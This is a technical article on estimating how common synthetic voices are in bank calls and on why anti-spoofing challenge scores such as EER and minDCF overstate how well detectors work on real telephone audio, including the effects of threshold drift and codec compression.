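The detector now looks much better at identifying synthetic speech, since two in three of its alarms are correct. But the fraud team must check nearly three times as many alarms to find the same 297 fraudsters.

Even a person who investigates a call may be unsure of the caller's purpose. One large US retailer told Pindrop about attackers who posed as virtual legal assistants and asked to close customers' accounts. Pindrop also describes virtual assistants that ask for account closures on behalf of real users, and expects this to become legitimate.

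### Correcting a flag rate

A bank might hope to measure its base rate by switching on a detector and counting the flags. But the share of calls flagged, *q*, includes the false alarms:

*q* = *bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*

Here *b* is the base rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate, as in the precision formula. If no machine has ever phoned the bank, *b* is zero and the detector still flags a share *F* of calls. Rearranging gives *q* − *F* = *b*(*D* − *F*), and so

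*b* = (*q* − *F*) / (*D* − *F*)

Epidemiologists use the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and the same method can estimate how common synthetic voices are on calls. If a detector catches 99% of synthetic voices and flags 1.1% of a bank's calls, the estimate depends almost entirely on the detector's false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | Estimated base rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
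|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.8% | 0.3% | 27% |
| 1.0% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1.1% | 0 | 0 |

If the false alarm rate is 0.8% instead of 1.0%, the estimate triples. With a false alarm rate above 1.1%, the formula gives a negative number, a sign that one of the inputs is wrong. The detection rate matters much less. With a false alarm rate of 1.0%, lowering the detection rate from 99% to 90% raises the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.11%, though a detection rate of 50% would double it.

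Few banks could measure *F* well enough. Suppose a test on 10,000 genuine calls produces 90 false alarms, a rate of 0.9%. The 95% interval is about 0.7% to 1.1%, so the base rate could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.4%. Narrowing the interval to 0.01 percentage points either side would take more than three million calls known to be genuine. The test calls must also resemble the bank's own traffic, or the estimate of *F* will be wrong however many calls are tested.

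The correction works well when the flag rate is far above the false alarm rate, which may not be true of Male's 3–5%. In Male's example, bots make 2% of calls, and a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 3% false alarm rate flags 4.8% of calls. If Reality Defender's 3–5% were the uncorrected flag rate of a similar detector, the true share would be between zero and 2.2%. If the company checked its labels or its detector has a far lower false alarm rate, the 3–5% could be about right.

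Pindrop's figures allow a more favourable inference. Its detector flagged 0.12% of calls in the first quarter of 2024. False alarms can't outnumber flags, so at most about 0.12% of genuine calls raised false alarms. If that limit held all year, most of the later rise to 2.11% came from real machine audio, including replays. But the limit applies only to that quarter's software, threshold and callers. Pindrop expanded its training set from 120 text-to-speech engines to over 500 in 2024, and retraining can change a detector's false alarm rate.

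Investigating flagged calls gives a firmer minimum estimate of how common synthetic voices are. If a bank investigates 300 randomly chosen flags and finds 30 synthetic voices, at least 0.11% of its calls are synthetic, whatever the false alarm rate. The voices the detector missed are harder to count. If the bank checked 3,000 unflagged calls and found no synthetic voices, the rate among unflagged calls could still be as high as 0.1%.

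### Different queues, different hours

A bank can estimate the fraud rate in one queue by multiplying its overall fraud rate by the queue's share of fraud calls and dividing by the queue's share of all calls. In Pindrop's data, 39% of fraud calls were attempts to take over an account. At banks, 19% of takeover calls sought access to online banking, and 34% tried to lift a restriction or push through a blocked payment. These groups make up about 7% and 13% of all fraud calls, and are the nearest available proxies for password resets and large transfers.

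The share of ordinary calls that each queue receives has to be assumed. If password resets make up 1–5% of a bank's calls, between 1 in 440 and 1 in 90 of those calls is a fraud attempt. If large or blocked payments make up 0.5–2%, the range is 1 in 100 to 1 in 25.

Harmless AI callers will probably make different kinds of calls from fraudsters. Male gives checking eligibility, claim status, balances and order status as examples. An alarm on a balance enquiry would then usually be caused by a customer's AI assistant, while an alarm on a call about a blocked payment would be more worrying.

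Base rates also change over time, sometimes because of a few people. Nine calls from one phone number to a regional bank in three days tested over 400 Social Security numbers in the automated menu. Known fraudsters called a global retailer ten times a month on average. AI agents can call at any hour, so their share of callers also depends on the time of day. If 100 of them call every hour, they are about 1% of callers at noon, when 10,000 people are also calling, and a third of callers at 2 a.m., when 200 people are.

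The table gives ranges for a bank in late 2026. The first cell is a measurement from 2024, and the others are estimates. For synthetic voices among all callers, the low end assumes that two-thirds of Pindrop's synthetic flags in 2024 were false and that the share of synthetic voices hasn't grown since. The high end assumes that Reality Defender's 5% is accurate. The last column projects Pindrop's 2024 numbers forward using its growth figure, and assumes that machine voices are equally common in every type of fraud.

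| Calls | Fraudulent | Synthetic voice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All callers | 1 in 650 (measurement) | 0.1% to 5% (estimate) | 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 1,700 (estimate) |
| Password resets | 1 in 440 to 1 in 90 (estimate) | 0.01% to 5% (estimate) | 1 in 8,700 to 1 in 230 (estimate) |
| Large transfers | 1 in 100 to 1 in 25 (estimate) | 0.05% to 5% (estimate) | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 60 (estimate) |

In the two smaller queues, the low estimate counts only fraudsters who use synthetic voices, and the high estimate assumes that AI agents are as common there as anywhere else. A bank whose security checks stop those agents before they reach the queue should expect a figure nearer the low estimate.

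## What do anti-spoofing challenge scores say about live use?

To work out how many of its alarms will be correct, a bank needs a detection rate and a false alarm rate as well as its base rate. Many published measurements of detection and false alarm rates come from the ASVspoof contests. Contest scores are a fairly good guide to which methods work better, but a much worse guide to how many callers a bank will wrongly flag. This is mainly because the organisers use the correct labels to calculate each detector's headline score at the threshold that suits it best, while a bank has to choose its threshold in advance.

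A detector can raise far more false alarms on other recordings than on its home test. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) took a detector with an EER of 0.21% on its home test and ran it at the same threshold on recordings from the web, where it flagged 78.7% of genuine speech.

### From a recording chamber to volunteers' homes

The ASVspoof challenge series grew out of a session at the 2013 Interspeech conference. Its first contest, in 2015, covered text-to-speech and voice conversion, and the 2017 contest covered replayed recordings. The 2019 edition combined all three. *ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best of 48 teams reached an equal error rate (EER) of 0.22% on synthetic speech fed straight into the system. The 2021 edition added phone lines and audio compression.

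Most of the genuine speech in these contests came from about 100 people reading aloud in one quiet chamber. According to *ASVspoof 2021*, the earlier recordings had little noise or distortion. In some of them, genuine and fake speech also differed in ways unrelated to synthesis, such as the length of the silence around the speech, and a detector could learn to tell them apart by these shortcuts.

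ASVspoof 5, which ran in 2024, took its genuine speech from LibriVox, a collection of free audiobooks that volunteers read at home or in an office on their own equipment. The data covers nearly 2,000 speakers. Wang and colleagues report that the organisers evened out peak loudness, clip length and surrounding silence between genuine and synthetic clips to stop detectors from using those differences as shortcuts.

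The organisers recruited two groups of speech synthesis experts to make the synthetic clips. The first group built the text-to-speech systems for the training data, and the organisers used their output to train stand-in detectors. The second group cloned other speakers' voices and tuned their systems to get past the stand-ins. The training and development sets each use eight synthesis methods, the final evaluation set uses 16, and no method or speaker appears in more than one set. Seven of the 16 evaluation methods include an adversarial filter, a small distortion designed to fool either the detector or the speaker verification system. The organisers also passed some of the evaluation clips, genuine and synthetic, through codecs and simulated phone transmission.

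Track 1 of the contest tested detection alone, and Track 2 combined it with speaker verification. The Track 1 evaluation set has 138,688 genuine and 542,086 synthetic clips. If a detector flagged none of the genuine clips, its false alarm rate would probably be below about 0.002%, by the 3/*n* rule. But the clips come from 737 people, so if false alarms depended entirely on the speaker, the limit would be about 0.4%.

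### The cost formula

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for dropping the EER as the main score in ASVspoof 5. A live detector needs a threshold chosen in advance, and the two kinds of error are not equally serious. The new main score is a detection cost function (DCF), which weights each kind of error by its seriousness and adds them up.

Let *F* be the false alarm rate, *D* the detection rate and *b* the base rate. The organisers assumed that a missed synthetic clip costs ten times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1, the average cost per clip is (1 − *b*)*F* + 10*b*(1 − *D*). Without a detector, every synthetic clip gets through, at an average cost of 10*b*. Dividing the first cost by the second gives the score:

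DCF = *βF* + (1 − *D*), where *β* = (1 − *b*)/(10*b*)

A perfect detector scores 0, and having no detector scores 1. The organisers assumed that 5% of clips are synthetic, which makes *β* 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. False alarms on 1% of genuine clips therefore add 0.019 to the score.

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, *β* is 99.9, and the same 1% of false alarms adds 0.999. A detector that flags 1% of genuine speech is therefore barely better than no detector, even if it catches every synthetic voice. With 99% detection and 1% false alarms, the bank with a million calls has 9,990 false alarms costing 1 each and ten missed synthetic callers costing 10 each, a total of 10,090. With no detector, it misses all 1,000 synthetic callers, at a cost of 10,000.

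| Base rate | *β* | DCF with 99% detection and 1% false alarms | Highest tolerable false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (ASVspoof 5) | 1.9 | 0.03 | 53% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9 | 1.01 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 999.9 | 10.01 | 0.1% |

The last column gives the false alarm rate above which even a detector that never misses a synthetic voice is worse than no detector. Under the contest's assumptions, such a detector could flag half of all genuine speech and still be worth having.

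These limits depend on the cost ratio as much as on the base rate. If missing a synthetic caller cost a bank 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, *β* would be about 1 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and the detector with 1% false alarms would score 0.02. The 2019 contest used a related score in which *β* depended on how often each synthesis method fooled the speaker verification system. For a method that rarely fooled it, *β* was about 26.

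### The 2024 results at two thresholds

Teams in the closed condition could train only on the contest's own data. The open condition also allowed outside data and pretrained speech models, provided that they didn't overlap with the evaluation set. Wang and colleagues published these Track 1 results, with the teams identified only by number:

| Entry | Condition and rank | EER | minDCF | actDCF | Cllr |
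|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T32 | closed, 1st | 8.61% | 0.244 | 0.996 | 0.95 |
| T24 | closed, 3rd | 10.43% | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.42 |
| T45 | open, 1st | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.79 |
| T27 | open, 3rd | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.19 |
| AASIST baseline | closed, 28th | 29.12% | 0.711 | 0.930 | 4.00 |

The minimum detection cost function (minDCF) is the lowest detection cost that any threshold gives on the evaluation set. The organisers can find that threshold because they have the labels, and the contest ranked teams by minDCF. The actual DCF (actDCF) is the detection cost at a threshold fixed before anyone sees the evaluation clips.

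The fixed threshold follows from the odds rule. Flagging a clip has the lower expected cost when the odds that it is synthetic, given its score, exceed 1 to 10, the ratio of the two costs. This happens when the likelihood ratio exceeds *β*. Under the contest's assumptions, a detector should flag any clip whose score is more than 1.9 times as likely for a synthetic voice as for a real one. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that ratio must exceed 99.9.

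The organisers applied this rule by treating each score as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. In ASVspoof a high score means genuine speech, so the rule flags every clip that scores below −ln 1.9, or −0.64. T45, which won the open condition, gave only scores between 0 and 1. It therefore never raised an alarm, and its actDCF was exactly 1.0, the same as having no detector. Fourteen of the 34 open entries had an actDCF of 1.0000, including those ranked first, second and fourth.

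This reveals little about how well those detectors separate genuine from synthetic speech, and poor scaling did not affect their rank. So a buyer could not tell from the ranking whether a detector was ready to use. T45 ranked above T27 but, unlike T27, did not work at the fixed threshold.

### Calibration and the Cllr score

T45's problem is easy to fix. Its scores looked like probabilities, and Wang and colleagues found that converting them to log odds, using ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) for a probability *y*, greatly reduced T45's detection costs across many thresholds. They had varied the assumed share of synthetic speech from 0.1% to 99.9%, and over much of that range the original scores did no better than flagging everything or nothing. T27's team had already calibrated its scores with logistic regression, which uses labelled clips to find the best multiplier and offset.

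The Cllr, short for log-likelihood-ratio cost, measures calibration and separation together without assuming a base rate. If *LR* is the likelihood ratio that a detector reports for a clip, then

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + *LR*) over genuine clips + average of log₂(1 + 1/*LR*) over synthetic clips]

A detector that reports a ratio of 1 for every clip, and so gives no information, has a Cllr of 1 bit. Cllr penalises confident mistakes heavily. For a genuine clip, a reported ratio of 99 adds 6.6 bits to the average, compared with 0.014 bits for a ratio of 1/99. A Cllr above 1, like the AASIST baseline's 4.0, means that a user who took the scores at face value would do worse than one who ignored them.

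A low Cllr still doesn't guarantee few false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly gives 1% of genuine clips a likelihood ratio of 99 in favor of synthetic speech and is almost perfect on everything else. Its Cllr is about 0.03, far better than any 2024 entry. But if 1 in 1,000 calls to a bank were synthetic, a 1% false alarm rate would make most of the bank's alarms wrong.

Calibration also has to hold on new data. In *WeDefense*, Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues (2026) present a free toolkit for building detectors and use it to test calibration on ASVspoof 5. They first converted a detector's outputs to likelihood ratios, correcting for the proportion of synthetic clips in the training data. In principle this should have calibrated them, but the actDCF on the evaluation set was 0.417. Calibrating with a logistic regression fitted on the development set lowered the actDCF to 0.224. This was slightly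 better than the 0.234 the detector would have scored at its EER threshold (EER 8.08%), which can only be set using the evaluation labels.

Calibration helped, but only partly. The resulting Cllr was 0.076 on the development set and 0.564 on the evaluation set, which contains other speakers and other synthesis methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting and to differences between training and test data. Both sets came from the same contest and collection of audiobooks, so a bank's calls would differ from the calibration data much more than the evaluation set does.

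### Moving a threshold to new recordings

Zhou and Wang measured the effect of a larger change in the data. They used a publicly released detector that combines XLS-R and AASIST and was trained on ASVspoof 2019. They froze the model and tested it on 3,300 genuine and 28,362 synthetic clips from that contest's evaluation set. The EER was 0.21%, and they kept the threshold that produced it.

They then ran the detector on In-the-Wild, a collection of 19,963 genuine and 11,816 synthetic clips of 58 celebrities and politicians from social networks and video platforms. With the old threshold, the detector missed only 0.3% of the synthetic clips but flagged 78.7% of the genuine ones, or about 15,700 clips. Judged by its EER of 11.2% on In-the-Wild, the detector had got worse but was still usable.

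Both numbers are correct. Genuine clips still tended to score higher than synthetic ones, so a new threshold could separate the two groups while misclassifying about 11% of each. But the scores of genuine speech from the web had dropped so far that most fell below the old threshold. Choosing the new threshold requires labelled clips from the new source.

The likelihood ratio of an alarm, *D*/*F*, is about 475 on the home test, which gives a precision of 32% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. On In-the-Wild with the old threshold, the ratio is about 1.3, so an alarm would raise a bank's estimate of the probability that a voice is synthetic only from 0.1% to 0.13%.

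The result does not depend on the exact threshold. With 3,300 genuine clips, a small range of thresholds fits the definition of the EER about equally well, and using the threshold at the other end of that range would have raised the share of genuine clips flagged to 80.2%.

Other detectors behave similarly. In *QBFF*, Firc, Innan and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary detectors on ASVspoof 5 as a baseline for testing whether a small quantum circuit improves a detector's scores. One had an EER of about 8% and a minDCF of 0.23 on both ASVspoof 5 and In-the-Wild, so by the usual measures it worked equally well on both. But its actDCF rose from 0.28 on ASVspoof 5 to 0.66 on In-the-Wild, and its Cllr from 0.56 to 2.1.

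### Why rescaling cannot change the EER

When a detector's scores shift on new data, engineers often try to shift them back with methods that need no labels. Zhou and Wang prove that many of these methods cannot improve the equal error rate (EER).

If a correction replaces each score *s* with *g*(*s*), where *g* always gives a higher output for a higher input, the clips stay in the same order. Any threshold on the new scores then splits the clips into the same two groups as some threshold on the old scores, and vice versa. The possible combinations of false alarm rate and detection rate therefore stay the same, and so does the EER, which comes from one of them.

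In the earlier table of ten clips, for instance, doubling every score means that a threshold of 1.00 flags the same clips, A to E, as a threshold of 0.50 did before. The AUC and the minDCF are unchanged for the same reason. Rescaling can change only where a fixed threshold falls among the clips, which affects the actDCF and the number of people wrongly flagged. Zhou and Wang conclude that anyone who reports a better EER after this kind of rescaling has made a programming error or let the labels leak into the method.

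### Seven attempted repairs

Zhou and Wang tried seven corrections on In-the-Wild. None used the dataset's labels or changed the detector's trained weights. For every method except quartile calibration, which sets its own threshold, they applied the same correction to the home data and then recalculated the threshold there.

| Correction | How it works | EER | Genuine clips flagged | Synthetic clips missed |
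|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 11.18% | 78.7% | 0.3% |
| Z-norm | Gives the scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 | 11.18% | 89.9% | 0.1% |
| Quartile calibration | Treats the top quarter of scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as synthetic, then fits a boundary | 11.18% | 47.3% | 1.5% |
| Mean alignment | Shifts the detector's features so that their average matches the home data | 11.18% | 93.2% | 0.1% |
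| CORAL | Also matches the features' spread and correlations | 11.09% | 87.2% | 0.2% |
| AS-norm, new clips | Compares each score with those of the 100 most similar new clips | 60.16% | 77.5% | 43.9% |
| AS-norm, home clips | Compares each score with those of genuine clips from the home data | 12.11% | 76.1% | 1.2% |
| Batch-norm update | Recalculates the network's internal averages on new clips | 11.23% | 78.3% | 0.3% |

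The three methods that preserve the order of the clips left the EER unchanged, as the proof requires. Of the others, only CORAL lowered it, and by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Z-norm and mean alignment made the false alarms worse because about 10% of the home clips are genuine, against 63% of the In-the-Wild clips. The home average therefore mostly reflects synthetic speech, and aligning the two averages pushes genuine In-the-Wild clips towards the scores of synthetic home clips.

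AS-norm comes from speaker verification, where the comparison recordings all come from people other than the claimed speaker. Here the new clips were a mixture of real and synthetic speech. The clips most similar to a synthetic one tend to be synthetic too, so comparing its score with theirs removes the difference the detector is meant to measure.

Quartile calibration was the only method that helped much. It reduced the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4%, though the detector still flagged nearly half of the genuine clips. It worked because In-the-Wild has plenty of both kinds of speech, so the top quarter of scores was largely genuine and the bottom quarter largely synthetic.

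Zhou and Wang then repeated the test on 30,592 clips from the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake set, of which 96% are synthetic. Without correction, the detector flagged 33.9% of genuine clips and missed 0.2% of synthetic ones. With quartile calibration, it flagged nothing. So few clips were genuine that even the top quarter of scores came mostly from synthetic clips, so the method fitted a boundary between two mostly synthetic groups. Fitting for longer gave a different boundary, but the result was still slightly worse than with no correction. CORAL, which had increased false alarms on In-the-Wild, reduced them a little here, from 33.9% to 30.5%.

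A bank's calls are unbalanced in the opposite direction. If 999 callers in 1,000 are genuine, almost all the scores in the bottom quarter belong to genuine callers, and quartile calibration would label them synthetic. A boundary that separated the two quarters as intended would flag at least 25% of all calls. Zhou and Wang didn't test a mostly genuine dataset, but the method would fail for the same reason, so it is unsuitable for a bank unless it is adapted to the real base rate.

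The study tested one detector and one rule for guessing labels, using only parts of the two ASVspoof sets. Its recordings come from the web instead of phone calls, so the 78.7% figure doesn't predict what any bank would see. But the study shows that an EER, however low, does not limit the false alarm rate when the audio changes. Zhou and Wang recommend that researchers publish, along with the EER, the error rates at a threshold carried over from the training data, and that they test any label-free correction with at least two different shares of synthetic clips.

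### What a ranking establishes

Challenges are good for comparing methods because everyone faces the same clips and the organisers control what data teams can use. In ASVspoof 5, the best EER was 8.61% in the closed condition, without pretrained speech models, and 2.59% in the open condition, where the top five entries all used them. Team T47 seems to have entered the same detector in both conditions, since its EER was 9.18% and its minDCF 0.266 in each. It finished second in the closed condition and 26th in the open one.

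The ASVspoof series also shows that a detector's good scores on older data may not carry over to newer data. AASIST and RawNet2 had been among the strongest detectors on earlier ASVspoof data, but as baselines in ASVspoof 5 they had EERs of 29% and 36%. In the closed condition, the hardest synthesis method to detect was MaryTTS, an old system that joins fragments of recorded speech, while the easiest were two recent voice-cloning systems.

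The ranking of individual detectors is less dependable. After the contest, Wang and colleagues asked the leading open teams to run their detectors on other datasets, and four agreed. Each dataset contributed 3,000 genuine and 3,000 synthetic clips. On ASVspoof 5, the four EERs were between 3.3% and 4.3%. On In-the-Wild and the 2015, 2019 and 2021 contest sets, every EER was above 10% except T43's 6.9% on In-the-Wild. T43 had the highest EER on ASVspoof 5 and the lowest on In-the-Wild, while T27 had the lowest on ASVspoof 5 and 13.4% on In-the-Wild. A bank that chose between these four by their contest results could easily have picked the wrong one for its own audio.

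The evaluation clips differ greatly from customer calls. The organisers acknowledge that all the genuine speech is audiobook reading, so the test includes no callers who hesitate, talk over a television or give one-word answers. Four in five clips are synthetic, and with that mixture more than 99% of alarms at T45's EER threshold would be correct. If 1 in 1,000 calls were synthetic and the error rates stayed the same, 3.6% of alarms would be correct.

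### Scores since 2024

Detectors have improved a great deal on this test. T45 combined six detectors to reach an EER of 2.59%, while Firc and colleagues (2026) got 4.71% from a single detector of a standard design, XLS-R with AASIST. Commercial products have much lower EERs than either. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, ran their company's detector on all 680,774 evaluation clips and report an EER of 0.14%. They also quote EERs of 0.38% to 0.79% for products from Modulate, Resemble, Whispeak and Hiya, taken from the public leaderboard Speech DF Arena, which may use a different selection of the clips.

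For a bank, the main advantage of the ARCAS result over the 2024 results is that the detector used its own preset threshold. It flagged 219 of the 138,688 genuine clips, or 0.16%, and missed 302 of the 542,086 synthetic ones. Its minDCF is 0.0036 and its actDCF is 0.0064. With *β* at 99.9, for a base rate of 1 in 1,000, its DCF would be about 0.16. T45 at its EER threshold would have a DCF of 2.6, well over twice that of having no detector.

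These companies' scores are not strictly comparable with those of the 2024 teams, because the companies did not have to follow the contest's rules on training data and the evaluation clips have been public since the contest. Selvarajan and colleagues also kept the threshold fixed and changed the recordings, which is a more useful test of the false alarm rate. The last column of the table applies their error rates to a base rate of 1 in 1,000, treating each call as one clip.

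| Test set | Genuine speech in it | Genuine clips flagged | Synthetic clips flagged | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | English audiobooks | 0.16% | 99.94% | 39% |
| SpeechFake | 13 languages | 0.42% | 99.92% | 19% |
| ShiftySpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube and read speech | 1.17% | 99.33% | 8% |
| ML-ITW | Social-media clips in 14 languages | 4.26% | 78.84% | 1.8% |
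| HQ-MPSD | Audiobooks in eight languages | 5.51% | 83.51% | 1.5% |

The false alarm rate of one detector at one threshold varies 35-fold. This is much better than the 2019-trained detector's result on In-the-Wild, but it still cuts the share of alarms that are correct from two in five to one in 67. HQ-MPSD draws on the same family of audiobook recordings as ASVspoof 5, and most of its false alarms come from Polish, where ARCAS flagged 22.3% of genuine clips. On another set, LlamaPartialSpoof, ARCAS flagged none of the 10,573 genuine clips. Selvarajan and colleagues advise customers to set thresholds using recordings from their own devices, codecs and languages.

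A bank has an advantage over researchers in setting the detector's threshold because nearly all its calls are genuine. It can run the detector silently for a few weeks and set the threshold at the score that only one call in 1,000 exceeds. As long as the calls stay similar, the false alarm rate should then be no higher than about 0.1%, whatever phones and accents the callers have. The bank needs no synthetic speech or labels for this step.

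It still won't know how many synthetic voices get past that threshold, and the usual contest scores don't show this. T45's minDCF of 0.075 is the lowest value of 1.9*F* + (1 − *D*) at any threshold. With *F* at 0.1%, T45 must therefore miss at least 7% of the synthetic clips in ASVspoof 5, but it could miss almost all of them. The full curve of missed clips against false alarms would give the miss rate for a given set of recordings, and Selvarajan and colleagues plot it for ARCAS. On ASVspoof 5, both errors stay close to zero along the whole curve. On social-media clips, replayed recordings and partly synthetic speech, ARCAS keeps missing many synthetic clips until the false alarm rate becomes large.

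## What does a telephone line do to detection?

A threshold set on a bank's own calls accounts for the effects of the telephone line, but it can't recover evidence that the line has removed. A phone call discards parts of the sound where voice generators leave traces, and its software adds other traces to human speech. Most studies that examined genuine speech separately found that heavy compression makes human callers look more synthetic to a detector.

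### What happens to the sound

Older telephone lines carry frequencies from 300 to 3,400 Hz, and newer mobile and internet calls carry roughly 50 to 7,000 Hz. Most of the energy in sounds such as "s" lies above 4,000 Hz, so the narrow band removes it, along with any traces of synthesis there. A detector can also mistake the missing frequencies for a sign of synthesis. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026) examined three detectors and found that one, SLS, reacts to missing frequency bands. Podonos has telephone versions of its test for both the narrow and wide bands, but Selvarajan and colleagues reported no results from them.

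G.711, the standard codec of landline networks, stores each of 8,000 samples a second in eight bits, or 64 kilobits per second (kbit/s). It adds a little noise but keeps the shape of the sound wave. Mobile codecs such as AMR, used on 2G and 3G, and EVS, used on 4G and 5G, can work at about a fifth of that rate because they mostly describe the voice instead of the wave. The phone sends settings for a filter that imitates the vocal tract, plus a code for the sound that drives the filter, and the other end rebuilds the speech. Opus, common in internet calls, combines this method with one that codes the frequencies directly. Even a real caller's voice therefore reaches the detector as the output of a speech model. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection*, suggest that this rebuilding also smooths away the small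 irregularities that reveal a fake.

When a call crosses from one network to another, it may be encoded and decoded several times, with a different codec each time. Each pass can remove more of the traces that the speech generator left and add more traces from the codecs.

Mobile and internet calls travel in packets, each typically holding 20 milliseconds of speech. When a packet is lost, the receiving software fills the gap with sound extrapolated from the speech before it. The loss removes a little of the evidence that a voice is synthetic, and the filling adds a little machine-made sound to human speech.

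Handsets change the sound before any of this happens. They suppress background noise, cancel echoes and even out the volume. On speakerphone they have more noise and echo to remove, because the microphone picks up the room as well as the voice. Noise suppression can hide fine irregularities in a fake. It also leaves pauses unusually quiet, and Staněk and colleagues found that another of their detectors, AASIST, often treated very clean silence as a sign of synthesis. Echo seems particularly damaging. *RTCFake* tested a detector trained on a mixture of original and transmitted speech and measured an EER of 5.6% on clean clips, 12.8% with office noise and 16.9% with echo.

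### The ASVspoof 2021 telephone track

*ASVspoof 2021* sent genuine and synthetic clips through telephone equipment. Its main evaluation had 14,816 genuine clips, from 67 people reading English aloud, and 133,360 synthetic clips, from 13 generators. The three wideband conditions were no transmission, the G.722 codec and Opus. The four narrowband conditions were two variants of G.711, the old GSM mobile codec at 13 kbit/s, and a call from a mobile phone in Spain over the public network, through unknown codecs. Entrants could train only on the clean 2019 recordings, although they could run those through compression software first.

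The ten best entries did better on wideband calls than on narrowband ones, and worst over GSM and the public telephone network. The organisers used an error score that covers the detector and a speaker verification system together. Lower is better, and a useless detector scores 1. For the hardest generator, a voice conversion system, the median score was about 0.4 without transmission, 0.7 over GSM and more than 0.8 over the public network. Distance made little difference, since calls from France to Singapore gave about the same results as calls within one building's network.

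The organisers judged the damage modest overall. The winning team had an EER of 1.32% across all seven conditions, and a later detector built on a large pretrained speech model reached 0.82%. But detectors could still use the silences around the speech as a shortcut, and the ten best entries did much worse on a hidden set of clips with the silences cut out. A long pause survives any codec, so a detector that relied on pauses would have seemed more robust to telephone lines than it was. The track also had no background noise.

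*Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) uses the same telephone recordings to test which traces of synthetic speech survive transmission. A simple classifier was trained on 36 acoustic measurements from the clean 2019 recordings. Its EER rose from 9.5% on clean speech to 23.5% on the telephone set, though part of that rise comes from generators that were not in the training data. Across the seven conditions, its EER varied by 13.1 percentage points. The EER of a version with only four measurements, all related to the first formant, varied by 3.4 points.

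The first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, averaged 666 Hz in the genuine training clips and 553 Hz in the synthetic ones. Both values are well inside even the narrow telephone band, so the difference survives a phone line, but it is a weak sign of synthetic speech. The four-measurement classifier had an EER of 22.9% on the telephone set, and one of the six training generators, a voice conversion system, had almost exactly the same average first formant as the human speakers.

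### How compression moves genuine speech

Staněk and colleagues built their three detectors on WavLM, a pretrained speech model similar to XLS-R, and trained them on ASVspoof 5. They traced scores back to the moments in the clips that produced them, and three researchers listened to those moments in 100 clips. AASIST relied most on pauses and background sound, the CA-MHFA detector on individual speech sounds, and SLS on word boundaries and the overall spectrum.

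Detectors consistently scored genuine clips as synthetic after heavy compression with 8 kHz AMR or Opus, and they found supposed evidence of synthesis across the entire recording. Listeners noted that the compressed speech lacked depth and that its energy stayed flat even in strong sounds.

The researchers then imitated this flattening on the whole evaluation set by turning down the loud parts of each clip and raising the overall volume. They kept each detector's threshold at its original EER point. They also tried replacing most of the detector's representation of each pause with an average of genuine silence.

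| Detector and change | EER before | EER after | Genuine clips flagged at the old threshold | Synthetic clips missed at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, loudness flattened | 4.06% | 6.78% | 8.38% | 4.61% |
| CA-MHFA, loudness flattened | 5.26% | 7.67% | 11.93% | 3.86% |
| SLS, loudness flattened | 3.98% | 7.32% | 9.82% | 4.18% |
| AASIST, pauses replaced | 4.06% | 5.08% | 0.01% | 99.99% |

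Flattening the loudness more than doubled the false alarm rate of every detector but barely changed the share of synthetic clips missed. Phones that even out the volume do something similar to a caller's voice, though usually less strongly.

The table also shows two kinds of damage, a shift in the scores and a greater overlap between those of genuine and synthetic clips. When the pauses were replaced, AASIST missed nearly every synthetic clip, yet its EER rose by only one point. All the scores had moved towards genuine, but the synthetic clips still ranked above most of the genuine ones, so a lower threshold would have restored nearly all of the detector's performance. Flattening the loudness caused both kinds of damage in CA-MHFA. A new threshold could reduce its false alarm rate from 11.9% to 7.7%, but it would then miss 7.7% of synthetic clips instead of 3.9%. Getting back to the original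 5.3% of false alarms would mean missing still more, because of the greater overlap.

Most of the other studies of codecs and calls report only an EER, which measures the damage to the ranking and not the shift.

### Training that ties codecs to fakes

Some of the bias against compressed speech comes from how developers train detectors. Many recent voice generators predict a sequence of codes, which the decoder of a neural codec turns into sound. Most of these generators are proprietary, so researchers make substitute training data by passing genuine recordings through a neural codec and labelling the results as fake. Only the codec's traces distinguish these clips from the originals, so a detector trained on them learns to treat such traces as signs of a fake. It can then mistake a genuine caller for a synthetic one if the caller's speech has been through a codec.

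Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested seven published detectors, three of which had this kind of training, on genuine and synthetic clips passed through seven neural codecs. The codecs raised the EER of XLS-R-2B, the largest of the three, from 0.15% to an average of 30.2% on ASVspoof 2019 clips, and from 1.0% to 51.2%, no better than guessing, on the Fake-or-Real collection. The EER of AASIST, which had no such training, rose from 0.8% to 7.5% on the ASVspoof clips.

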